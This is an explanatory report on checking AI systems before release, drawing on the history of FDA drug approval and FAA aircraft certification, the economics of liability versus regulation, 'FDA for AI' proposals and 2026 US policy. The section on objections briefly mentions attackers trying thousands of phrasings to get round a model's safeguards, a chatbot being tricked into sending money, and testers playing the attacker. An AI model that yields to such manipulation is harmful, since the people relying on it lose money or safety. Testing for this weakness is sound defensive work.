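# Checking AI systems before release: risk assessment, bias testing, safety evaluation, and the aviation and medicine models

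## What checking before release means, and how drugs and aircraft came to need it

Pre-deployment assessment of an AI system means any required check of the system before people outside its development team use it or are affected by it. The check may be a study of what could go wrong, a comparison of how the system treats different groups of people, or an attempt to make it do something dangerous. Some laws have the developer do this work and keep the records, while others require an authority or an outside body to accept the results before the system goes on sale. The idea comes largely from older industries, especially medicines and aircraft. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper on AI regulation, lists the approval process of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the models that experts cite most.

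Some rules about dangerous products, such as liability and recall, apply after someone has been hurt. The injured person or a public authority then has to show that the product was at fault. Until they do, the maker usually has nothing to prove and the product stays on sale. Testing and approval rules apply before harm occurs, and they require the maker to produce evidence that the product is safe. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe, because it can stay on sale under a liability rule but not under an approval rule.

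If a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants and lawsuits are the only protection, a rejected applicant must find out that a program scored the application and then get enough data to show that the score was unfair. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, points out that people affected by AI often never learn that it was used, and that those who do may lack the information or power to seek redress. A rule requiring checks before release makes the bank or its supplier, who have the data, determine whether the scores are fair.

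Many rules fall between lawsuits and approval. They require a developer to test a system and record the results, but not to get permission before releasing it. Under an approval regime, the developer may not release a product until an authority approves it.

People use the words for all this loosely, and an assessor who mixes them up can end up answering the wrong question.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
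| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm | A pharmacy's chatbot sometimes states the wrong dose |
| Risk | How likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be | A wrong dose in one answer out of 5,000, with poisoning as the possible result |
| Risk assessment | Finding the hazards, judging the risk of each and deciding which to reduce | Before launch, the pharmacy works out how its chatbot could mislead customers and which answers a pharmacist must check |
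| Bias test | A comparison of a system's results across groups of people | An employer counts what share of men and what share of women a CV-screening program passes on to interview |
| Safety evaluation | A test for harmful things that a model can do, tends to do, or that a user can make it do | Testers try to coax a homework chatbot into explaining how to make a poison |
| Audit | A check of a system, or of the evidence about it, by someone independent of the team that built it | An outside firm recalculates the employer's figures from the raw records |
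| Approval | An authority's decision that a developer may release a product | A medical regulator clears a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, and hospitals can then buy it |

A hazard can carry very little risk. A chatbot that invents film plots and one that invents drug doses both pose the hazard of stating falsehoods, but only the one that invents doses needs much work. None of the tests in the table amounts to permission to release a system. A developer can run a bias test, get a bad result and release the system anyway, unless a rule forbids it.

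### The US drug laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 defined "adulterated" and "misbranded" products, let the government seize them, and made manufacturers list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, on the label. Manufacturers did not have to show that a drug was safe or effective.

*FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod, describes the government's heavy burden of proof. In 1911, in a case about Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court held that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity but not false promises of a cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning such promises if they were "intended to defraud", so officials had to prove what a seller believed. In the 1930s they tried to do this with Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that diabetics were taking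 in place of insulin. The seller produced grateful letters from customers, and officials produced death certificates showing that the same customers had died of diabetes. The court found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale until the law changed.

A poisoning in 1937 changed how drugs were checked before release. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that 633 shipments were sent out. Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required such a test. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to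 The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

The recall that followed went about as well as a recall can. The FDA put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and with state and local officials they recovered a little over 234 of the 240 gallons. The missing six gallons or so had killed more than a hundred people. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the rest only because Massengill had happened to call the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It contained none, so it was misbranded. Ballentine notes that the FDA would have had no case if Massengill had called it a "solution".

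The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to produce evidence of safety from "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" before selling a new drug. Junod explains that the law presumed most drugs would go on sale. A company could start selling unless the FDA objected within sixty days, a period that could be extended to 180. An FDA history describes this as pre-market approval, which slightly overstates the requirement, because the government had to act to stop a sale. The Act did not require proof that a drug worked, although officials blocked some worthless cancer and diabetes remedies by classing them as unsafe.

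The evidence that came in was often poor. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company's doctor would hand samples to local physicians and get back letters along the lines of "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors also gave for morning sickness, exposed a different gap. The Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* (2024) relates that the drug caused thousands of malformed births across Europe. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had concerns about it, and the agency never approved it. Ballentine credits the 1938 system with that escape, mostly rightly. But the company had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who passed them to patients without saying the drug was experimental. The FDA's anniversary booklet *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*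 counts 17 American cases of birth defects from thalidomide. The 1938 review covered sales, and until 1961 the FDA had not used its powers over experimental use. The same gap opens when a company lets selected customers try an AI system before launch.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which changed the burden of proof in two ways. A new drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, where before it could be sold if the FDA didn't object. The maker also had to show "substantial evidence" that the drug had the effect claimed on its label. That is a fairly weak legal standard, below "preponderance of evidence", and a new drug did not have to be better than existing ones. The law was strict because a late compromise required the evidence to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Testimony to Congress had made clear that this meant, at the least, control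 groups and random allocation of patients. The amendments also required researchers to get patients' informed consent and let the FDA take an approved drug off the market.

The FDA also had to re-examine every drug it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and thirty expert panels did the work. Regulations issued in 1970 required manufacturers contesting a withdrawal to provide at least two positive clinical studies. Dozens of companies had asked for hearings by the end of 1971, and the FDA did not find sufficient data to support any of the requests.

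### A drug's path today

Researchers first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals to find the doses at which it becomes toxic. Before giving it to people, the developer files an Investigational New Drug application (IND) with the FDA, containing the animal data, manufacturing details and the plan for the first human study. The FDA has 30 days to let the study start or impose a "clinical hold". Holds are rare, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research. An ethics committee must also approve the plan.

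Human testing runs in three phases before approval. The sizes and lengths below come from the FDA. The failure rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which reports data from the industry analyst Citeline.

| Stage | People | Length | Main question | Share that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose can the body tolerate? | 53% |
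| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs of an effect, and what are the side effects? | 72% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug benefit a defined group of patients? | 45% |
| FDA review | None | | Does the evidence support the label? | 8% |

Multiplying the pass rates gives 0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92, or about 0.067, so roughly one drug in fifteen that enters phase 1 reaches the market. The FDA's own guide gives undated pass rates of about 70%, 33% and 25–30% for the three phases. The two sets of figures differ widely for phase 3, but the FDA's also multiply out to between 6% and 7%, so the overall rate is probably sound. Some drugs fail because they are unsafe, but companies also drop drugs that show no effect or that would be the third to enter a crowded market.

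A developer with good enough results submits a New Drug Application containing all the animal and human data. FDA specialists review it together with the proposed label, and the label matters more than it might seem to. The 1962 standard asks whether the drug works under the conditions of use that the label sets out, so what the FDA approves is a drug for a stated purpose. Larger phase 4 studies can follow once the drug is on sale, because a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a rare side effect. (Medical devices follow a separate route, with three classes of rising strictness.)

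The FDA is changing how much human evidence it wants. Its guide still tells developers to bring data from two large controlled trials, but in February 2026 two of the agency's top officials announced a new default of one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), which made that announcement, also includes the arithmetic in favour of two trials. A drug that does nothing will look good by luck in one trial about 250 times in 10,000, and in two independent trials about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025). If 400 useless drugs reached phase 3, about ten would pass a single trial by luck, and on average 0.25 would pass two.

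Prasad and Makary reply that developers no longer test inert substances blindly, and that a badly designed trial misleads no matter how often it is repeated. The point about bad trials is fair, but it doesn't change the arithmetic for good ones. The change is also smaller than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a database of every novel drug approved between 2016 and 2024, and finds that since 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval has been one. Kaplan worries about how this affects the strength of the evidence. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Draft guidance followed in June.

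The agency is also loosening the early stages of the process. A pilot programme launched in September pairs drug makers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

### An aircraft's path

Federal checks on aircraft are older than federal checks on drug safety. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for issuing airworthiness certificates, licensing pilots and investigating accidents, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). The present system rests on the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which also followed a disaster. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two collisions between civil and military aircraft followed in the spring of 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing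 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and Congress passed the act that summer.

People tend to overstate the parallel with drugs. Elixir Sulfanilamide was a bad product that nobody had tested, whereas the Grand Canyon collision was mainly a failure to keep sound aircraft apart. The most urgent purpose of the 1958 Act was to provide air traffic control for the coming jets, but it also gave the new Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), power over how manufacturers design and build aircraft. Kreindler's *Federal Aviation Act*, a law firm's summary, quotes the agency's authority to set minimum standards for "the design, materials, workmanship, construction and performance of an aircraft".

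A manufacturer with a new design first agrees with the FAA on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design has to meet. These come from the published airworthiness standards, and the FAA can add special conditions for features too new for the standards to cover. Both sides therefore know what counts as passing before the evidence comes in. The manufacturer then writes a certification plan explaining how it will show that the design meets each requirement.

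The applicant then gathers evidence, much of it before the aircraft flies. Under the federal rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the applicant must submit the type design (the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft), test reports and computations. Engineers analyse the structure and systems, including how often a dangerous failure might occur. Inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, since testing an aircraft that differs from them proves little about the design. Flight tests follow under an agreed plan. As in drug law, the burden of proof is on the applicant, who must show that the aircraft meets every applicable requirement, explain to the FAA how it has shown this, and sign a statement certifying compliance. The FAA makes its own finding after the tests and inspections.

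If all goes well, the FAA issues a type certificate. The FAA says certification usually takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended certificate, which covers a major change to an existing design, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that a type certificate approves a design but does not allow any aircraft to fly. Two more approvals are needed before an aircraft can carry passengers. For a production certificate, the manufacturer must show that it can consistently reproduce the approved design, which the FAA's *How it Works* treats as a separate phase. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. An aircraft with a badly fitted rudder would fail this last check even if its design were flawless.

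### Testing the product or controlling the design

Medicine mostly tests the finished product on people, because nobody can yet reliably calculate what a molecule will do in a human body. The phase 2 figures are good evidence of this. Every drug in that phase had promising laboratory work behind it and had passed phase 1, but 72% went no further.

No regulator would allow an aircraft's safety to be tested on 3,000 volunteers, as a drug's can be. But engineers can calculate a great deal about loads, materials and the failure of parts, so the rules also cover design and manufacturing, and flight tests largely confirm what the analysis predicted.

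The two overlap somewhat. Aircraft do fly before certification, and the FDA inspects drug factories and sets manufacturing standards. But those standards mainly ensure that each batch matches the drug tested in the trials. The FAA reviews an aircraft's design drawings, whereas the FDA takes little interest in how a chemist arrived at a molecule.

An assessor of an AI system can ask for either kind of evidence. Following medicine's approach, the assessor would run the CV-screening program on several thousand real applications and count who gets through. Following aviation's, the assessor would ask where the training data came from, what the developers required of the program before they built it, and what they did about each fault they found. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because test results may not hold for applicants unlike those in the sample, and development records can show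 that a team was careful without showing that the program works.

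## Why governments copy this model for AI, and what it costs

Checking every product before release costs money even when the product is harmless, while a liability rule costs little until somebody gets hurt. Anyone who wants AI systems checked before release therefore has to explain why fear of lawsuits would not make developers careful enough.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better. Lawsuits do better where the company knows more about the risk than an official does. They can also be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where harm occurred, whereas a regulator has to check every company. Safety rules do better where the company could not pay for all the damage, or where the victims would probably never sue.

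In the formal model in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation is enough alone. A regulator who knows too little about the risk requires the wrong amount of care, and a company that might escape paying for harm takes too little. Using both generally works better than using either alone, which is a reason for caution when a company argues that passing a test should protect it from being sued.

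### Four conditions that favour checking first

Some harm can't be repaired. A bank that wrongly rejects an applicant can grant the loan a year late and pay compensation, but no one can do anything similar for a patient who died of a wrong dose. The number of people one fault affects matters too. If one recruiter dislikes applicants with foreign names, they can apply elsewhere, but if four hundred employers buy a CV-screening program with the same bias, the applicants will face it at every one of them. A fault in a general-purpose model can affect even more people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which calls these systems foundation models, warns that so many products depend on each one that a single failure could have catastrophic effects across all of them.

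Harm can also become permanent more slowly. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a dilemma that David Collingridge described for technology in general: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, so many people rely on the technology that it is hard to change. The paper treats this as a reason to regulate AI early. It is equally a reason to keep early rules general, since nobody yet knows which harms they should address.

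A second condition is that buyers cannot judge the product's quality. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price gives the example of a diabetic whose insulin dose is recommended by an opaque program. The patient can't check that the dose is correct, and the doctor and the insurer will struggle to, because they lack both the expertise and the maker's private data. A careful maker then has trouble charging more for its care, since buyers can't see it. With many AI systems, the buyer is also not the person at risk. An employer may be content with a program that turns away good applicants, because the employer never meets them.

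The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less when the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets sells a product that could do $1 billion of damage. Bankruptcy caps its loss at $50 million, so it has reason to take only as much care as a $50 million accident would justify. It also has little reason to insure against the rest, because most of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear. A company that no victim manages to sue is in much the same position, however wealthy it is. The AI Now Institute points out that it is hard to prove what caused a harm when an AI system contains components from several suppliers.

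The last condition concerns evidence, much of which will never exist unless someone demands it. Tests cost money, and a bad result can put off customers and help the other side in court. A good result is worth less than it should be, because buyers can't easily tell it from advertising. AI Now draws a similar lesson from the FDA. It says the drug industry was largely opaque before the agency existed, and that the duty to investigate and document drugs built up a field of expertise.

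Some AI uses meet these conditions far better than others. Tutt (2017), who proposed a new federal agency in *An FDA for Algorithms*, still accepted that most machine-learning programs need no such check. A program that predicts which soap someone will buy does little damage when it is wrong. The table roughly sorts four uses.

| Use | Irreversible or widespread harm? | Hidden quality? | Could the maker escape paying? | Would evidence be missing without a rule? |
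| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film recommendations | No | No, viewers see the results | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
| CV screening | Widespread, if many employers use one program | Yes, above all for applicants | Yes, since few applicants learn enough to sue | Yes |
| Insulin dosing | Irreversible | Yes | Depends on the maker's size | Yes |
| A frontier model that can break into computer networks | Both | Partly, since outside experts can test it | Yes, for the largest harms | Partly, since some developers test voluntarily |

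The case for checking a CV-screening program is that its quality is hidden and lawsuits are rare, while the case for checking the frontier model is mostly the size of the possible harm, so an assessor would look for different evidence in each. Routine comparisons of which applicants get through are very useful for checking the screening program, but they would show almost nothing about whether the frontier model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers.

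### What people mean by an "FDA for AI"

Tutt's version is based on the idea that nobody fully understands how these products work. Tutt's earlier blog post, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016), compared future algorithms to drugs, whose benefits and harms are hard to predict or explain. The article's best example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Asked for a US city, it answered "Toronto". Its engineers had several plausible explanations but did not know which was right, and they had no ready way to teach it not to repeat the mistake.

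The agency that Tutt proposed would set standards, require disclosure, and decide whether companies could sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms. The maker of such an algorithm would have to show that it was "safe and effective" for its intended use and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. Tutt was writing with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis in mind, and both have an intended use. A chatbot that writes poems, code and legal letters does not have one in the same sense.

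The Ada Lovelace Institute took up that harder case in 2023, after interviewing 20 experts. It compared general-purpose models with the FDA's class III medical devices, the riskiest class, and judged the models to be at least as complex and potentially as dangerous. It proposed that a regulator approve the model itself and, in critical areas, each product built on it. Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs, and outside auditors would check the evidence before approval. The institute also addressed funding, which many proposals neglect. It wanted the regulator to be funded at a level comparable to safety bodies such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

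AI Now's 2024 memo, from a meeting of experts on the FDA and AI, calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor." AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagree about where pre-release approval would work. The institute wants it for general-purpose models, because risks spread from there. AI Now thinks FDA-style review translates best to finished applications, where someone can state the product's purpose and test whether it meets it. Listing in advance everything that could go wrong with a base model may be impossible, so the memo suggests borrowing from financial regulation for base models and, at the least, requiring documentation. Both positions are reasonable, since a risk may be best stopped at the general-purpose model but best measured in the finished application.

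The AI Now memo also calls for proof of benefit. The 1962 drug law required companies to show that a drug worked, whereas AI policy has mostly focused on whether systems do harm. On this view, the developer of a CV-screening program would have to show that it finds better employees and that it treats men and women alike, because a useless program would pass a bias test if it treated everyone equally badly.

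In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more sceptical about approval regulation for frontier models. They define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on required experiments. They argue that simply copying the FDA's model would fit badly because the regulated product is hard to define, several companies share the work of building and deploying it, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms. They still think better testing and experience with milder rules could make approval workable later.

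*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its scheme on the FAA's. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. During supervised training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a certification basis, as for an aircraft, and on an experiment to show that the model meets each requirement. The developer could release the model only after running the experiments and having the regulator check them. Control starts before training because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, and its developer could secretly use it inside the company.

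In *Stratospheric safety standards*, Ouyang describes an MIT-led paper on health AI by Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly and colleagues that draws on aviation more for how it learns from failure than for how it certifies designs. The paper proposes an independent body to audit malfunctioning health AI, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not enforce the rules. Doctors who reported an unintentional unsafe act would get limited immunity, as pilots do. Doctors would also train on AI tools more as pilots train on aircraft; according to the paper, becoming an airline captain takes about 15 years. "The aviation model" can therefore mean a check before release or a good system for investigating accidents, and anyone who invokes it in a proposal should specify which.

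### Officials who made the comparison

In 2025 the US government was moving away from such ideas. The new administration had revoked the previous president's executive order on AI safety and, as Eguiluz and colleagues recount, warned in its AI Action Plan against "smothering" the technology in bureaucracy. Then in spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws, alarmed officials. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration might order a process for such models to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) reports the remark and the change of course in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

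The plan was much weaker than the comparison suggested. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked draft order that gave the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, but only if the company agreed. Under one clause, the order could not be read as creating a licence. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that an order issued in June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Because companies can refuse, this is not an approval regime.

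Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, told the Financial Times in July that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Democrats in Congress have been more receptive to the idea. In September Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon called for "the equivalent of FDA controlling new drugs" and said experts at a recent briefing had recommended such an agency (Merison, *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety*, 2026).

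Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the same case on a podcast on 6 October, according to ifeng's Chinese report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton argued that AI companies should face at least the requirement that drug companies do. Before selling a drug, a company has to convince the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. Hinton guessed that things could get much worse within a year or two, but said this was speculation. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that Hinton had heard the idea discussed at a closed briefing for senators, and doesn't think AI development can or should stop. The proposal puts the burden of proof on companies but leaves open what the proof would consist of, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

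### Objections and replies

**No fixed intended use.** A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the label that ties a drug's approval to a stated purpose, and the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that a process built to judge devices in narrow contexts may miss the model's unexpected abilities. One reply is to approve uses rather than models, so that a hospital's triage tool needs approval even if the model beneath it does not. Another is to test the model only for a short list of dangers that matter whatever the use, such as help with making weapons. Drug approval also restricts use less than the objection assumes, because American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for purposes not on its label. These replies work well for products with a definite job, but they don't cover unlisted harms that come from ordinary use of a general model.

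**AI safety tests have no agreed endpoint.** Researchers in a cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after five years, but there is no equivalent number for a safe chatbot. *Certified Safe* splits this problem into two of its five main challenges, writing a complete list of requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring. The evidence that reached the FDA after 1938 was poor at first, but standards improved over decades because companies had to submit something and officials could reject it. Still, in the first years of such a regime for AI, people would trust approvals based on tests that experts later found embarrassing.

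**Deliberate misuse.** Unlike the physical hazards an aircraft faces, someone trying to misuse a model will look for its weaknesses, trying thousands of phrasings until one works. Average performance over ordinary use therefore tells an assessor little about misuse. Tutt's standard requires measures against misuse, and drug regulators do something comparable when they consider whether patients might abuse a painkiller. Testers can also play the attacker. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist whom Goldman interviewed, supports testing models but expects them to stay fragile however much they are tested, and advises companies to "design the system as if the model can still fail". For an assessor, this means examining what surrounds the model, for example whether a chatbot that a user has tricked can send money.

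**Fast product cycles.** If approving an AI model took as long as approving an aircraft, several generations of models would come and go in the meantime. Krishnan warned that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" and that companies would need a team of lawyers to release anything. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* calls licensing and related proposals a recipe for technological stagnation. This is a strong objection to copying the drug timetable, but the 2026 federal plans involved 30 or 90 days. *Certified Safe* also has the two sides write the requirements while the model is still training, so that step adds no delay. Frequent updates are harder to deal with. A regulator will fall behind if it reviews every update, but if it reviews none, its approval will soon apply to a version that has been replaced.

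**Open-weight release.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. They cannot then recall every copy. This strengthens the case for checking models before release, but it also makes any one country's approval requirement less effective. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, argued in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months, and that America should harden its own systems rather than constrain its companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting platforms to remove harmful models, which would make them harder to find but would not eliminate them. A national approval regime can still govern what hospitals, banks and employers in that country use, but it can do much less to stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

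**Capture by incumbents.** Expensive rules favour companies that can afford them, and regulators who depend on industry for expertise or money may come to share its outlook. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes both points and suggests lighter duties for small companies with few users. It also wants compulsory industry fees to fund the regulator. AI Now warns that the FDA's fees give companies leverage, because the agency has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. The two positions are compatible if the law sets the fee and the companies have no say in how the regulator spends it.

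Large AI companies evidently disagree about whether approval rules would help them. Critics sometimes point out that leading developers have asked for such rules, and *Certified Safe* counts the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters. But according to Görgen, in May 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that develop frontier models, each spoke to the president shortly before the signing fell through.

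**Political misuse of a veto.** A government that can block a model can also punish a company it dislikes or demand favours in return for approval. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, worried in May that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

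The usual reply is that a proper agency has safeguards. Görgen notes that the FDA makes its rules in public and that companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas the draft order gave the testing to the National Security Agency, whose evaluations are classified. Agreeing the requirements in advance, as in aviation, also helps, because an official then has to explain which one a product failed. The stronger reply seems to be that officials had already found a way to block releases without an approval law. Krishnan promised that there would be no FDA for AI weeks after the government had made Anthropic withdraw a model. Companies therefore still faced a veto, but without published criteria or a clear route of appeal.

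### Evidence from drugs and aircraft

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of premarket review is economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 drug amendments. Peltzman used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that fewer than half that number did. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

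Later work suggests that the law was less to blame for the decline in new drugs. They had already become rarer before 1962, and they became rarer in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the number of new drugs with what companies spent on research. By that measure, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen roughly as much as Britain's, the law cut it by about half. But Britain introduced a milder review of its own in those years, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

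Peltzman's estimate of the law's benefits is weaker than his estimate of its costs. He judged whether drugs worked largely by whether people kept buying them, and found little sign that the law had saved consumers from useless ones. But the case for premarket review is based on the assumption that buyers often can't tell whether a drug works, as the diabetics who bought Banbar couldn't.

A more useful question for a regulator is how strict to be for each product. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) treats this as a problem of minimising expected harm. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. The FDA's customary threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. The paper used data on how much suffering each disease causes to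 estimate the best threshold for each. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the FDA's.

The same reasoning applies to AI, though the numbers do not. A program that spots a deadly infection hours before doctors can should have a faster route to release than one that ranks job applicants slightly more cheaply, because patients die while the first is delayed, whereas employers only pay a little more while they wait for the second. The calculation requires an estimate of how often a test passes a bad product, and nobody has that estimate for many AI tests.

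The argument from aviation has the most impressive numbers but some of the weakest reasoning. Eguiluz and colleagues put the odds of a fatal crash in 1959 at 1 in 25,000 per flight for passengers in the United States and Canada, against about 1 in 29 million in recent years in the United States or Europe. They credit regulation for this more than thousandfold improvement. Regulation surely caused some of it, but over the same period airlines replaced piston engines with jets, and radar, weather forecasting and flight simulators improved. Regulators required some of these changes after crashes, airlines adopted others for their own reasons, and there is no unregulated airline industry to compare with.

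Ouyang cites the NTSB's description of 1929 as the worst year for fatal accidents, with 51, equivalent to about 7,000 a year at today's level of flying. That was three years after the Air Commerce Act. Timing alone doesn't show that the Act caused crashes, and it is equally poor evidence that the 1958 Act ended them.

In 2024, *Certified Safe* praised the FAA's process because American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, though this was a failure of traffic separation and had little to do with aircraft design. Two crashes that do bear on design are missing from the American count because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. They killed 346 people aboard Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which the FAA had certified.

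### What the AI rules might cost

Most estimates of what these checks cost for AI are forecasts. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that meeting its requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of 5 to 9% of the system's value. A company without a quality management system, the standing procedures by which a company controls its own work, would pay much more. The supporting study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large medical device maker already has such a system, but for a start-up with ten employees it could be the largest compliance cost.

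*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that the estimate applied the costs of high-risk systems to all AI investment, when the strict rules would cover only a small share of it. The objection looks right. All of these figures predate the final law, and the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so they are no guide to what a frontier developer will spend.

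Hinton's billion dollars would be a much larger expense. *Certified Safe* projected that training a top model would cost about that much by 2027, so an approval process on the scale of a drug's could double the bill. But most of a drug company's money goes on trials and on drugs that fail, and a 30-day review of a finished model has no comparable expenses.

### Deciding whether a delay is worth it

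An assessor can compare the harm that testing is expected to prevent with the cost of delaying release. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and testing would avert that harm 60% of the time. The expected saving is 0.05 × $10 billion × 0.6, or $300 million, so testing is worth a delay that costs $200 million. If the chance of harm is 2%, the expected saving falls to $120 million and the same delay is not worth it.

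| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Share that testing averts | Expected saving | Worth a $200 million delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $10 billion | 60% | $300 million | Yes |
| 2% | $10 billion | 60% | $120 million | No |
| 5% | $10 billion | 30% | $150 million | No |
| 0.5% | $100 billion | 60% | $300 million | Yes |

The third row shows that a delay may not be justified if the test is poor, even when the danger is real. In the last row, the harm is unlikely but so large that waiting is worthwhile. Most arguments about frontier models concern cases like this.

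With the same numbers, a developer might skip a test that society would want. If the developer bears the whole $200 million cost of the delay and has $1 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that $1 billion. Its expected saving from the test is therefore 0.05 × $1 billion × 0.6, or $30 million, and it will release without waiting. It would need assets of almost $6.7 billion before the test saved it as much as the delay cost. Even a developer that could cover the full $10 billion would save only $150 million if it had a 50% chance of escaping suit, so it would skip the test too. These two problems, inability to pay and escape from suit, are Shavell's reasons for safety rules.

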